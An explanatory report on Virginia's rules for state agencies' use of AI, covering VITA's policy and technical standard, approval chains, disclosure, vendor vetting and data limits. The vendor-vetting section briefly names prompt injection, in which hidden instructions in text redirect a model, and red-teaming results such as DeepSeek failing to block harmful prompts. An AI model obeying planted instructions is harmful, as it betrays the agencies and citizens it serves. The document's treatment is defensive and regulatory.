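# Virginia's rules for state agencies' use of artificial intelligence

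## What are Virginia's AI rules for state agencies, and what legal force do they have?

Virginia has binding rules for how its executive branch agencies buy, build and use artificial intelligence. The Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA), which runs and oversees information technology for those agencies, writes and applies the rules. They consist of a 2024 policy, which VITA revised in June 2026, and a separate technical standard, which VITA first drafted in 2023. The rules apply to private companies only as suppliers to an agency.

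VITA's statutory roles include providing policy and standards for technology, and it had about 350 staff in November 2025, according to *Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission Brief* (Osmond, 2025), a presentation to the state legislature's oversight body (JLARC). It serves 65 executive branch agencies, according to *Virginia’s artificial intelligence registry faces transparency challenges, study shows* (Virginia Mercury, 2025). The state's chief information officer, called the Commonwealth CIO, heads VITA and approves its policies and standards. Robert Osmond held that post when he gave the presentation. Michael Watson held it by May 2026, according to JCOTS, the legislature's commission on technology and science.

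Most agencies also answer to a secretariat, the office of a member of the governor's cabinet who supervises a group of agencies. Under the AI rules, one cabinet member, the Secretary of Administration, is the last official who must approve an AI system.

### The policy and the technical standard

VITA's current *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Utilization Policy* (2026), numbered EA400, allows an agency to deploy AI only where there is "a clear, positive outcome for Virginia's citizens" and only after a series of officials has approved the system. It also requires agencies to tell the public about AI and to protect personal data. Several of these duties were new in 2026.

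The technical standard sets the requirements an AI system must meet. VITA issues it under its general architecture standard, EA-225, and gives the requirements numbers such as AI-105. According to VITA's web page *Artificial Intelligence*, the standard applies to agencies and suppliers, to existing and new uses of AI, and to both stand-alone products and AI embedded in other systems. A manager who wants a chatbot for an agency's website would therefore check the policy to learn whether the project may proceed and who has to agree, and the standard to learn what requirements the chatbot must meet.

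The names are easy to confuse. VITA called the 2024 version of the policy "Policy Standards for the Utilization of Artificial Intelligence", and in the preface to the 2026 version it still calls the policy "this standard".

### How the rules came about

VITA's first draft of the technical standard is dated 4 August 2023, before Governor Glenn Youngkin issued Executive Directive 5 that September. The directive led to a set of recommendations on AI in December. On 18 January 2024, Youngkin signed Executive Order 30, which put the policy and the technical standard in force.

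Executive Order 30 covered more than state agencies. The Governor of Virginia's announcement, *Governor Glenn Youngkin Signs Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), described rules for agencies, guidelines for AI in education, a call for separate law enforcement standards, and $600,000 in proposed funding for pilot projects. The order also created a task force to make continuing recommendations on the standards and pilots, according to a JLARC staff briefing, Sarte, Jansson and Lesemann's *VITA Update 2025* (2025). The task force delivered its final report, *Commonwealth of Virginia AI Strategy* (2026), on 14 January 2026. Three days later, Youngkin's successor, Abigail Spanberger, issued her first executive orders.

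Official accounts differ on who made the rules. Youngkin's office referred to standards "enacted by EO 30". The Office of Regulatory Management's *Overview of the AI Task Force* credits the Governor's Office with issuing them. *Governor Youngkin's Executive Order on AI*, from Virginia's community college system (VCCS), describes the order as directing VITA to develop them. The difference bears on what happened in 2026, because a rule that exists only by a governor's order ends when a later governor withdraws the order, while a rule the Commonwealth CIO made under powers from the legislature can remain in force. The August 2023 draft is some evidence that at least the technical standard was made under the CIO's powers, because VITA was working on it before Youngkin had issued either document.

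The policy's dates also conflict. The first version is dated 17 January 2024, the day before Youngkin signed the order, but VITA's version table in the 2026 edition dates the original to 26 May 2024. *U.S. Governor Issues Executive Order Establishing AI Standards* (Werner, 2024), a company blog post updated in February 2026, gives June 2024 as the date of formal publication, but it is weaker evidence than VITA's own table.

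VITA does not explain the different dates. Most likely, January is the date of the text that Youngkin put in force, and May is when VITA added the same text to its series of architecture publications. If so, agencies have had to follow the policy since 18 January 2024, and the later dates are administrative.

According to the version table, the revision of 30 June 2026 added guidance on disclaimers and a new section on agency governance, and included edits for readability and clarity. VITA left the placeholder "(Date)" on the line for the policy's effective date.

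### Who must follow the rules

The policy binds all executive branch agencies and the state's institutions of higher education, which VITA collectively calls "agencies". By its terms, it does not bind the legislature, the courts, or city and county governments. It applies to contractors indirectly because agencies must vet their AI vendors, put certain terms in their contracts, and keep a form showing that contractors with access have read the policy.

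VITA lists three exemptions:

- AI that defends the state's security systems
- AI embedded within standard commercial software products
- AI research and development, and teaching programs, at public institutions of higher education

These exemptions are from VITA's approval process, not from the policy as a whole. A security team that runs an AI tool to detect intrusions can skip the approvals, but the exemption doesn't release it from the policy's other rules, such as those on handling citizens' data. Research and teaching are outside the policy entirely, because VITA also excludes them in the policy's statement of scope. A public university must still follow the policy in its other work, such as when its personnel office wants to use AI to screen job applicants.

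The exemption for embedded AI probably matters most in practice. VITA's policy does not define "standard commercial software products", and vendors now routinely add AI to ordinary office software. Governor Spanberger wrote in *Executive Order 22* (2026) that companies have built AI into devices and services in ways that users "cannot control or avoid". If the exemption is read broadly, much of the AI that state employees use every day never goes through approval. According to VITA's page, the technical standard does apply to embedded AI, so an agency might not need approval for a feature in its word processor but still have to meet the standard's requirements for it.

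An agency that cannot meet a requirement may apply to VITA for an exception. The policy contains no penalty for ignoring a requirement. VITA's leverage comes from using its policies and standards when it sets up contracts and when it reviews agencies' procurements, security, budget requests and strategic plans. VITA will therefore be involved at some point when an agency wants to buy a large AI system, but it may not be involved when staff start using a free tool.

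### What the rules rest on since September 2026

Spanberger signed Executive Order 22 on 18 September 2026. Most of it concerns data centers. The part on AI creates a rapid-response task force, and its target is the risk that technology companies' products pose to Virginians, with little bearing on how agencies use AI themselves. The order also rescinds Executive Directive 5 and Executive Order 30, but some of the standards from Executive Order 30 stay in force until the state replaces them, according to All Virginia News' *Spanberger’s EO 22 Rewrites Virginia’s Data-Center Rules Without Declaring a Moratorium* (2026). (The directive in question is Youngkin's. Spanberger has since issued an Executive Directive 5 of her own, on diesel prices, as the Governor of Virginia's *Executive Actions* shows.)

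All Virginia News does not name the standards that survive. Executive Order 30 produced or called for several sets of rules, and Youngkin's office called those on agencies' use of AI and on law enforcement "standards" and those on education "guidelines." Judging by that wording, the surviving standards most likely include VITA's policy and technical standard.

VITA also appears to treat its AI rules as still in force. Its AI page marks Executive Order 30 as rescinded and lists Executive Order 22 in the same section, but still presents the technical standard as a current requirement. In October 2026, after the rescission, VITA issued instructions for a new version of the AI registry, its record of the AI systems that agencies use or propose to use.

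The policy also has a second footing, which does not depend on any governor's order. In the June 2026 edition, VITA cites no executive order as authority, although Executive Order 30 was still in force at the time. It cites six provisions of the Code of Virginia, the state's body of statutes:

| Provision | Subject, as VITA describes it |
|---|---|
| § 2.2-2006 | Definitions |
| § 2.2-2007 | Powers of the CIO |
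| § 2.2-2007.1 | The CIO's duties in technology planning and budgeting |
| § 2.2-2009 | The CIO's duties in the security of government information |
| § 2.2-2012 | Powers and duties in the procurement of information technology |
| § 2.2-603(F) | Agency directors' authority over technology, data security and risk management |

On this reading, the end of Executive Order 30 removed a governor's endorsement but did not change the CIO's power to set technology policy. This seems to be the better view of the policy's current force, and it would hold even if the list of surviving standards omitted the policy.

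VITA's descriptions of these provisions, however, concern information technology in general, and none mentions AI. The provisions closely fit some parts of the policy, such as the rules on buying systems and securing data. They fit less well with the duties to label AI-written text and to tell job applicants about AI in hiring, which are less obviously matters of technology management. The power to make policy also doesn't oblige the CIO to have one on AI. The CIO could weaken or drop the AI policy without a vote in the legislature, because updates go through the state's process for guidance documents.

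It is also unclear who would write the replacement that All Virginia News mentions. One candidate is a new AI Policy Planning Unit in the Office of the Chief Transformation Officer. Executive Order 22 creates the unit to support the task force, according to a passage quoted on the blog Blue Virginia in *VA Gov. Abigail Spanberger Lays Out "New Nation-Leading Standards and Initiatives"* (lowkell, 2026). The Secretary of Administration co-leads the task force, and so is involved in both the new unit and approvals under the existing policy. The governor's list of executive actions, which runs to 23 October 2026, contains no new order on agencies' use of AI. The last AI item on the list is a directive about preparing for cyber threats.

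### The attempt to write the rules into statute

Some legislators had already tried to put rules for the state's use of AI into statute. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2046* (2025), which Delegate Anthony and seven other patrons offered on 13 January 2025, covered the development, deployment and use of "high-risk artificial intelligence" by public bodies. It would have added a new chapter, 55.6, to the Code and amended § 2.2-2007, the section on the CIO's powers that VITA now cites. Senator Aird carried a bill on the same subject, the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 1214* (2025), and two Senate committees proposed new versions of it that January.

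House Bill 2046 reached the Senate, where the Committee on General Laws and Technology proposed a substitute text on 12 February 2025. The substitute kept the new chapter and the change to the CIO's powers but dropped amendments to two other parts of the Code. The bill does not appear to have become law. VITA's June 2026 policy cites nothing from chapter 55.6, which it probably would if the legislature had enacted a chapter on the same subject a year earlier.

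One argument for leaving the matter to the executive is that executive orders can be limited in scope. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative association of state legislators, praised Executive Order 30 as narrow. An order of this kind controls what the government does with AI and places no general duties on private developers. Executive rules are also quicker to make and change. Under Youngkin, rules took effect about four months after his directive, and VITA could rewrite its policy in 2026 without waiting for a legislative session. AI changes so fast that a definition of "high-risk" that legislators chose in early 2025 might already have needed amending.

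A governor can also rescind an executive order as quickly as a predecessor signed it. Spanberger ended Executive Order 30 in an order mainly about data centers, which left agencies to work out which standards still applied. A statute would have prevented that. It could also require the CIO to do what is now discretionary, and the term "public bodies" suggests a reach beyond the executive branch. The Code provisions that VITA cites address the concern about continuity reasonably well, but the content of the rules is still whatever the current CIO approves.

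The legislature has since passed a resolution ordering a study of AI by JLARC (2026). It asked JLARC to evaluate whether the state's AI policies allow innovation while limiting risk, and to identify options for a governance structure that would ensure "continuing rigorous oversight". JLARC's October 2026 report called for more expertise, both to regulate AI within state government and to draft laws on it, according to Dickens in *Report calls for more expertise to regulate AI’s use within state government* (2026). Several lawmakers told Dickens that they expected action in the 2027 session. Delegate Cliff Hayes said that Virginia will regulate AI that year, as Kutner reported in *Delegate* (2026).

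Hayes's colleagues have reason to be careful about how broadly they write AI bills. Many AI bills stalled in the 2026 session after President Trump threatened, in a December 2025 order, to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Virginia had more than $800 million at stake, according to Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026). The stalled measures it described dealt with chatbots that talk to minors and with AI in insurance claims and mental health treatment. A bill limited to the state's own use of AI would differ from these and might be easier to pass.

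## What must an agency do before it uses an AI system?

An agency must justify its proposed use of AI, describe the system in VITA's registry, get approvals from inside and outside the agency, and meet the technical standard. Most of this happens before the agency signs a contract.

### The business case

The policy requires an AI system to benefit citizens, and VITA lists six purposes that qualify, such as shorter waits for services, fewer bureaucratic delays and a lower cost of dealing with government. These are broad enough that a competent manager could fit almost any proposal under one of them. But saving the agency money is not on the list, so the sponsor of a purely internal tool has to explain how citizens gain from it.

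The agency must also show that AI is "the optimal solution", which is harder. It must first examine other technology and changes to its procedures, and write up the comparison in a regulatory impact analysis. The analysis must cover costs and benefits, data sources and methods, alternatives, and "digital sovereignty". VITA added that last term in 2026 without defining it, but it usually means control over where data and systems are and whose laws govern them. VITA's *Policy Standards for the Utilization of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states that agencies "should" make this comparison, but VITA changed the word to "must" in the 2026 version.

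The state's Office of Data Governance and Analytics has published a form, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, that makes the comparison more concrete. The agency compares its proposal with making no change, buying a tool without AI, changing only the process, and using a different kind of AI. It gives a cost and a reason for rejecting each alternative. VITA lists the form as a resource, not a standard, so completing it is probably good practice rather than a duty. Neither document sets a threshold for "optimal". The manager who wants the AI system will often write the comparison, and the later approvers are the main check on it.

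The agency must also state in the registry whether the AI will make recommendations to a user or decisions on the user's behalf. This statement can be misleading even if it is accurate when written. If busy staff accept nearly everything a tool recommends, the tool is in effect making the decisions, and the policy has no test for this.

### Which uses an agency must register

The policy requires an agency to register any internal or external AI system that it wants to develop, implement or buy, apart from the exempt categories. VITA applies this less strictly than it reads. According to VITA's *AI frequently asked questions (FAQ)*, an agency need not register a system that is internal, uses no data about people, and is not part of a production system, meaning one in live use. It must register a system that meets any of these conditions:

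- It faces the public or others outside the agency.
- It uses data about people.
- It is in a production system.
- It supports a process that is essential or critical to the agency's work.
- It includes sensitive data, as the state's security standard defines it.
- It needs a review of cloud services.

A system can meet the conditions for both exemption and registration. For example, a prototype that runs on made-up data in a test environment qualifies for exemption, but it may need a cloud review, which triggers registration. In such cases, VITA requires the agency to register the system. VITA also wants agencies to register any test system they plan to put into production. Agencies usually intend to use the prototypes they build, so the exemption probably covers little beyond early experiments. Agencies must also register old systems that meet any of the conditions for registration.

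VITA's answers about chatbots seem to conflict. Under one, any use of AI for official business must be registered and approved, even if the tool is free, and employees may not open an unapproved tool on a state device. Under another, staff may brainstorm or summarize public information without registering, as long as they use no state data and the output does not guide official action. The most likely reading is that a product needs approval once, and low-risk uses of an approved product need no separate registration. By November 2025, VITA had made Microsoft's Copilot Chat available to all executive branch agencies, according to JLARC's *Overview on the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA) and AI* (2025). On this reading, an employee could brainstorm with Copilot Chat but not with an unapproved free chatbot.

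An agency may also be unsure whether its software is AI. VITA's technical standard, the *Enterprise Architecture Standard (EA-225)* (2023), classes robotic process automation (software that repeats routine office tasks) as a weak form of AI. But *Executive Order 30 and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Heslinga, Smith and Cherkis, 2024), presented at a briefing for agencies, excludes "robotic processes", data search and automated workflows. An agency with such software should ask VITA before deciding that it has nothing to register.

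The registry entry covers the system's purpose, the sensitivity of the data, any bearing on public safety, the model's architecture and algorithm, its inputs and outputs, and the underlying data sets. An agency that buys a system will need the vendor's help to complete the entry.

### Who approves the system, and on what grounds

Inside the agency, the responsible manager must evaluate seven criteria before approving a system. So must the agency's information technology representative (AITR) and information security officer (ISO), where applicable. In the 2026 policy the criteria are:

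- fairness, meaning no unlawful discrimination or disparate impact based on traits such as race, age, disability or lawful source of income
- benefit to citizens and to the agency's objectives
- the degree to which humans monitor and validate the outputs
- risks to cybersecurity, privacy, health and safety, and the steps taken against them
- proper stewardship of the state's data
- costs and benefits, including those of the alternatives
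- the developer's warranties on safety, security and reliability, and any gaps in them

The 2024 policy had eight, because it listed risks and guardrails separately. VITA also changed the wording on fairness. The 2024 text referred to "unlawful disparate impact", but the 2026 text applies "unlawful" only to "discrimination". Read literally, the new text would rule out a system that affects age groups differently for a lawful reason. VITA probably did not intend this, since it described the rewording as editorial.

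Only some of the criteria set conditions that a system must meet. Approvers must verify that a system is fair, but they only have to "assess" how much human oversight it has. An approver could find that a system has little oversight and still satisfy that criterion, although the policy separately requires humans to validate AI outcomes for bias. According to JLARC, VITA applies the criteria in the technical standard when it reviews a use case. The policy gives no separate criteria for the Secretary of Administration.

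The officials outside the agency have changed since 2024:

| Stage | January 2024 policy | June 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | AITR and ISO | AITR and ISO |
| VITA | VITA and the Commonwealth CIO | VITA and the Commonwealth CIO |
| Cabinet | The agency's own secretariat | Secretary of Administration |
| Ethics | Secretary of Administration, in consultation with the Governor's Chief Counsel | No separate review |

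On paper, the new approval chain no longer includes the agency's secretariat, the ethics review or the governor's lawyer. But the ethics review may never have been a regular step. VITA's *Registering AI tech* (2024) added the agency head to the chain, ended it with the agency's secretary and included no ethics review. The data governance office's form calls for the review "as needed". VITA's earlier *AI frequently asked questions (FAQs)* also limited the secretary's approval to external AI, although the policy required it for internal systems too.

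The loss of the agency's secretariat from the decision therefore probably matters more. A secretary who supervises an environmental agency knows its programs and will hear the complaints if a tool goes wrong. Under the 2026 policy, that secretary's office receives notices about the system but has no vote.

One official now sees every system that reaches the last stage, including internal ones, and can hold agencies to the same expectations. For most agencies, the final approver is also no longer the person who supervises the agency, who may want its project to succeed. But all these systems must now wait for one office, which may have less time and know less about each program.

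VITA's policy and its technical standard are inconsistent on approvals. Requirement AI-004 of the standard still calls for approval by both VITA and the agency's secretariat. The policy most likely prevails because it is newer and more detailed, but until VITA amends AI-004, a cautious agency would also ask for its secretariat's approval.

An agency gets its use of AI approved before COV Ramp, VITA's separate review of cloud vendors. Agencies pay for COV Ramp, and VITA chose this order so that they don't pay to review a vendor for a use it rejects.

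### The technical requirements

The technical standard has dozens of numbered requirements, all mandatory. An agency must obtain a separate exception for each deviation before it develops, buys or deploys the system. The standard itself exempts AI in "common commercial products", so it most likely doesn't cover the AI feature in a word processor either.

Several requirements depend on how much an outage would hurt the agency. AI-401 places each system in one of three categories, and AI-402 to AI-404 set recovery targets for those categories. The targets limit how long a system may be down (recovery time) and how much recent data the agency may lose, measured in time (recovery point).

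| Category | Effect of an outage | Recovery time | Recovery point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission essential | Immediate and catastrophic for the agency's mission | Under 15 minutes | Under 15 minutes |
| Business critical | Significant disruption | 4 hours | 4 to 24 hours |
| Non-critical | No significant effect | 24 hours | 25 to 48 hours |

AI-105 requires a "human in the loop" when AI is part of a mission essential or business critical process. VITA defines the term loosely, as humans helping the computer make correct decisions. The data governance office's form defines it more strictly, as a human reviewing each decision before anyone acts on it.

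AI-105 is weak because it depends on harm to the agency's operations, not harm to the person affected. A college could manage without its scholarship-scoring tool for a week, but a student could lose a year of study because of a wrong score. If the college classed the process as non-critical, AI-105 would not require a human to check that score. Another requirement, AI-005, partly addresses this by calling for human oversight in matters involving race, sex, disability and similar traits.

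VITA recognizes that human review also has limits. The standard's glossary includes "automation complacency", a state in which people with several tasks stop paying enough attention to the automated one. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone does not cure it. VITA requires training on ethics, bias and other subjects, but none of its numbered requirements specifically addresses this problem.

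AI-601 requires yearly certification that a system is trustworthy, based on a list of characteristics from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The system should be valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias managed. VITA does not name a certifier or set a passing score. On the data governance office's form, the agency commits to completing the assessment itself, so the certification is closer to a self-review than to an outside inspection.

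Testing under AI-602 continues while the system is in use. The agency must check the assumptions behind the design, then the model, then the whole system in its real setting. It must also keep monitoring for errors and for "drift", when a model becomes less accurate because conditions have changed. The standard calls for "highly accurate responses" but sets no minimum accuracy for a model's answers. Its 90% threshold, in AI-710, applies to data quality.

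An agency must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unexpected ways (AI-603), and it must have a continuity plan for when the AI fails (AI-013). Models must be able to give "explanations or insights" into how they reach decisions (AI-615).

### Does the black-box ban exclude most modern AI?

The policy goes further than AI-615 by banning "black box" AI, which VITA defines as systems "whose decision logic cannot be explained", from any decision-making or approval process. The ban has no exception for low-risk decisions. It also appears to cover tools that only make recommendations, since a recommendation is part of the process.

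Read literally, this would exclude large language models and most other large neural networks from such work. These models compute their outputs from millions or billions of numerical weights, set during training. An engineer can look up every weight and still be unable to say why the model gave a particular answer. Agencies could use the models to translate a web page or transcribe a meeting, but not to help decide who gets a license.

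The state does not seem to read the ban this way. The Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Model Card Guidebook & Template* describes a model card, a document that records how an AI system works and how an agency will monitor it. The guidebook includes deep neural networks and large language models in its examples of model types, so the office evidently expects agencies to use them. For moderate- and high-risk systems, the card must contain an explanation of the system as a whole, which ranks the factors that matter most, and an explanation of each individual prediction.

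To explain an individual prediction, developers use a method such as SHAP or LIME. SHAP calculates how much each input contributed to the difference between that prediction and the average prediction. LIME builds a simple model that imitates the complex model for cases similar to the one being explained. In the guidebook's example, a system gives an application for food benefits a 98% likelihood of approval. Low household income adds 0.42 to the score, three school-age children add 0.28, unemployment adds 0.18, and savings subtract 0.09.

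A caseworker or an applicant who wants to challenge the result can use such a list. It can also expose problems. In the guidebook's ranking for the whole system, the applicant's age has 8% of the weight. Age is one of the traits in the policy's fairness criterion, so an approver who saw this would have to ask whether using age was lawful.

But these methods only estimate which inputs moved the result, and the estimate can misrepresent how the model works inside. They also work better for models whose inputs are meaningful factors, such as income and family size, than for language models, whose inputs are fragments of text. A score for each fragment may explain very little. The Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Explainability Template*, the card that agencies fill in and attach to their registry entries, has the same boxes for both kinds of model.

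The office's impact assessment form lets an agency describe its system as explainable, "partially explainable" or a black box, and only the last answer prohibits use in decisions. In practice, the ban requires agencies to produce some explanation and excludes few types of model outright. This is a sensible way to apply it, but it is much weaker than the policy's wording, and VITA has not stated how much explanation is enough.

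### May an agency use a product that is not on VITA's list?

AI-002 limits agencies to AI systems "appearing on" VITA's technology roadmap, a list of products and their status. The FAQ contradicts this, saying that a product's absence from the roadmap "does not prohibit use" and that the agency may propose the product through the normal approval process.

VITA needed the looser rule because an agency that followed AI-002 and used only approved products from VITA's AI roadmap would have had almost nothing to choose from. The only approved product in VITA's *COV Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technology Roadmap* (August 2023) is UiPath's automation platform, a robotic process automation product, and VITA's staff said in 2024 that this kind of software was not AI. The roadmap lists ChatGPT and dozens of other products as "Proposed", a status that VITA's *EA Roadmap Definitions* does not explain.

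VITA itself has evidently not kept to the 2023 list. It made Copilot Chat and the translation tool Smartling available across the executive branch, though neither is listed. It may have updated the roadmap since, or it may treat approval of a use as sufficient. The FAQ is the better guide to what VITA will accept, but a mandatory standard takes precedence over it, and VITA still tells agencies on its *Enterprise Architecture* page to request an exception if they cannot comply with a roadmap. An agency with an unlisted product should ask VITA in writing whether it needs an exception.

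### A hypothetical example: screening permit applications

Suppose a state agency takes 60 days to decide a typical permit application from a business. A manager wants a tool that reads each application, flags problems and scores how ready it is for review, so that staff can start with the complete ones. Virginia Mercury reported that a Virginia agency already uses AI to review and approve water permits faster.

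The manager first considers alternatives to AI. A web form that rejects applications with missing attachments would be cheaper and would need no AI approval. If missing attachments cause most of the delay, AI is not the optimal solution and the project should end. If they cause only a third of it, and the rest comes from contradictions in applicants' written descriptions of their sites, which a web form cannot catch, the manager has a case for AI.

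The tool is external under the policy, even though only staff will see the scores, because it analyzes data about individual businesses. It will also be in live use, so the agency must register it. In the registry, the manager writes that the tool makes recommendations and that staff decide every permit. A complete entry would add that the score sets the order of the queue, which means a business with a low score will wait longer even though no official decided that it should.

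Next, the manager chooses to have a language model extract facts from the site descriptions, such as the size of the site, and a small decision tree turn those facts into a score. The tree works like a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. Staff can check the facts against the application and follow the tree by hand. The agency would struggle to explain a score that the language model produced by itself. The data governance office estimates that the model card for a moderate-risk system will take 8 to 12 hours.

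For the fairness criterion, the agency tests whether owners who write English as a second language get lower scores for equally complete applications. If they do, the tool may discriminate by national origin, and the agency has to fix the tool before continuing.

Staff could sort applications by hand for a day, so the manager classes the tool as non-critical, with a recovery time of 24 hours. But AI-105 depends on how critical the process is, and issuing permits may well be business critical for this agency. If so, AI-105 requires a human in the loop. Having an employee decide each permit clearly meets that requirement for the permits, but less clearly for the order of the queue, so the manager also has an employee review the lowest scores each morning.

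The AITR and ISO approve the entry first, then VITA and the CIO, then the Secretary of Administration. The vendor's cloud service then goes through COV Ramp. The purchase may also need separate approval from the CIO, which VITA requires for cloud services and for many purchases of $250,000 or more. On launch day, the agency has a way to switch the tool off and go back to handling applications in the order they arrive.

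A year later, the manager wants the tool to approve the simplest permits automatically. This changes its role from recommending to deciding. The agency would have to update the registry, and the data governance office's form calls for a new assessment. The policy does not specify whether the agency must repeat all the approvals, but the manager should go back to the officials who gave them, because they agreed to a tool that only ranks applications.

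## What must agencies tell the public, and how must they protect data?

After an agency gets its approvals to use an AI system, it must still tell people about the system and limit what the system and its vendor do with people's data. The policy sets out these duties in some detail but provides few ways to enforce them. Most of the rights a citizen can enforce in court come from an older privacy statute.

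### Notices and disclaimers

VITA's 2026 policy requires public disclosure whenever an agency uses AI in a process, decision or output that affects citizens or businesses. It lists five situations:

- A person is interacting with an AI system instead of a human.
- An agency is going to use AI to make a decision about a person, who must hear of it beforehand.
- AI generated an image, video, audio recording or text.
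- An agency uses AI in hiring or employment decisions. Both applicants and employees must know.
- A public website uses AI to deliver services.

The policy also prescribes the disclaimer's wording. If AI produces a decision or output directly, the disclaimer is "This decision or output was generated by artificial intelligence." If AI only assists in a broader process, the disclaimer instead uses the phrase "created with assistance from artificial intelligence". A third disclaimer, new in 2026, labels content as "generated with the assistance of artificial intelligence".

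VITA's 2024 policy let agencies use "a similar statement" instead of the official wording, but the 2026 text dropped that option. The state's data governance office ends its own AI forms with a note that the office used AI tools and that human editors are responsible for the content. On a public leaflet, that note would have met the 2024 policy but would not meet a strict reading of the 2026 policy, even though it gives readers more information than the official wording does.

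The advance notice is a bigger change. The 2024 disclaimers went on the decision or output, so a person might first learn about the AI from a refusal letter. Now the person should know earlier and can ask questions or send better information, but the policy gives no right to opt out. Whether agencies must give advance notice when AI only recommends a decision is also unclear. The policy covers AI that an agency uses "to make a decision", so an agency whose staff make the final decision could argue that it does not have to give notice.

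The labeling rule doesn't specify how much AI involvement requires a label. If an employee asks Copilot to fix the grammar in a letter, it is unclear whether AI "generated" the text. AI in standard commercial software is exempt from approval but still subject to the labeling rule. Labeling everything an agency's software touches will soon lead people to ignore the labels, while labeling only text written entirely by AI will leave out most of the agency's AI use.

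When AI makes decisions that affect citizens, the agency must also disclose how it used the AI, how far humans validated and oversaw the decisions, and any ways to appeal. This requirement does not create a right of appeal. The 2024 text made this explicit with the phrase "if appealing is an option", and the Office of Data Governance and Analytics' impact assessment form includes a "No appeal available" box.

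Under the 2024 policy, the disclaimer for a product from an outside vendor was also supposed to name the data sets the product used, their cutoff date, any known biases and the owner's warranties. VITA left this list out of the 2026 policy without explaining why. Much of it was probably impractical, since developers of large language models rarely disclose all their training data, and few people applying for a license care about a cutoff date. But the requirement to disclose known biases was worth keeping, because an applicant would want to know, for example, that a phone system often misunderstands certain accents.

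Some of the list remains in VITA's technical standard. The standard requires a clear public description of how a system uses AI, the data sets involved and the value it provides (AI-103). It also requires labels on AI in state web systems (AI-102) and periodic opportunities for public participation when a system involves information about individuals (AI-007), but doesn't specify how often these opportunities must occur.

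### Vetting vendors

The vetting rules have barely changed since 2024. Before an agency uses a vendor's AI, it must review the vendor's test results, including any from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or misbehave), and work with the vendor to fix problems. It must also read the audit reports, warranties, license terms and other documents, and check that the vendor's staff and resources go through security screening. Under the policy, a vendor's failure to supply security information is a warning sign but doesn't automatically rule out using its AI.

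The agency must keep an inventory of third-party components, including hardware, software, data and foundation models (the large general-purpose models that many products depend on). It must also watermark material that generative AI produces. VITA describes watermarks as a deterrent to attacks that extract data or copy a model. A watermark can help show afterwards that someone trained a rival model on the output, but it cannot block either kind of attack.

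The Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* gives agencies a checklist that includes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read, and membership inference, or working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The form also separates agencies that have tested the product on representative data from those "relying on vendor claims".

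The form's questions about updates may be its most useful. Approvers assess the current version of a product, but the vendor may replace the underlying model a month later. The form, unlike the policy, requires a chance to test updates to high-risk systems before they go live.

### Contract terms

Under the 2026 policy, every contract with an outside AI vendor must contain four terms:

- The vendor may not use citizens' personal information to train or improve commercial AI products.
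- The vendor must comply with the Government Data Collection and Dissemination Practices Act, the state's privacy statute for public bodies.
- The vendor must delete the data within 90 days after the contract ends, unless the law requires it to keep them.
- The vendor may not share data with affiliates or partners without explicit approval.

The ban on training is stricter than the data governance office's form, which allows training on state data with explicit permission and controls. But the ban covers only personal information, so an agency that wants to protect its internal memos has to negotiate a separate term. The deletion term also leaves a gap, because a model trained on the data may retain traces of it. The form includes suggested terms for deleting data from models too. VITA does not specify whether agencies must amend contracts they signed before the revision.

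These terms, and several of the data rules described below, most likely arrived with the June 2026 revision, although VITA's version table does not mention them. An intermediate text, which VITA marked "Revision 3" and dated 27 June 2024, contains none of them and only adds the exemptions from the approval process to the January text. VITA's FAQ from September 2025 does not mention the contract terms or yearly audits, and the data governance office's impact assessment form, which follows the 2024 policy, lists only the older data rules.

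The dating is uncertain because the version table also omits Revision 3, and VITA could have issued another text in between. An agency that relied on the table to learn what had changed would still have missed some of the most demanding additions.

### The ban on DeepSeek

On 11 February 2025, Governor Youngkin signed Executive Order 46, *Banning the Use of DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence on State Government Technology*, which bans applications by the Chinese developer DeepSeek from state technology regardless of vetting. State employees and contractors may not download or use them on state devices, and no one, including visitors, may use them over the state's wireless networks. The Secretary of Public Safety and Homeland Security can certify exceptions for public safety.

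Youngkin cited reports that the app contained code that could send login information to China Mobile, a state-owned company, and that its iPhone version could send data unencrypted. Researchers had also found an exposed database with more than a million lines of sensitive information. Cisco reported that the model blocked none of the harmful prompts in its tests.

The order covers DeepSeek's applications. It doesn't address other companies' products that run DeepSeek's downloadable models on American servers. Most of Youngkin's reasons concern where the data go and wouldn't apply to such products, but the models' weakness against harmful prompts might. An agency's inventory of foundation models should at least show that a product uses a DeepSeek model.

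Executive Order 46 remains in force until a governor amends or rescinds it, and VITA still lists it as guidance. It is easier to enforce than most of the policy because Youngkin told VITA to block the applications and gave agencies one week to report that they had complied.

### Rules for data

The policy limits an AI system to the data necessary for its stated purpose, and the agency may keep that data only as long as the purpose requires. Agencies must monitor for anomalies, track security tests, and ensure that people know when a system is using their data to produce outputs or automated decisions.

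Agencies must also let people consent to the use of their data "whenever possible". VITA does not explain when consent is impossible or what happens to someone who refuses. A person who needs food benefits cannot easily refuse, so this rule probably protects people less than the limits on which data an agency may use.

Those limits come from both the policy and the technical standard:

| Type of data | Where an agency may use it | Source |
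|---|---|---|
| Data the state already shares with the public | Any AI system, including publicly available ones | AI-706 |
| Non-public data, whatever their level of confidentiality | Approved state AI applications in the state's cloud environments | AI-708 |
| Sensitive, confidential or protected data | Private AI systems that only state users can access | 2026 policy |
| Data sets that include confidential data | No AI system, if read literally | AI-709 |

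The last two rows conflict. The data governance office's form resolves this by allowing confidential data in an AI system after proper de-identification, which means removing or altering details that could identify someone. The policy's rule also seems to prevent a public chatbot from using a person's health records to answer a question about their own case, because people outside the government can use the chatbot.

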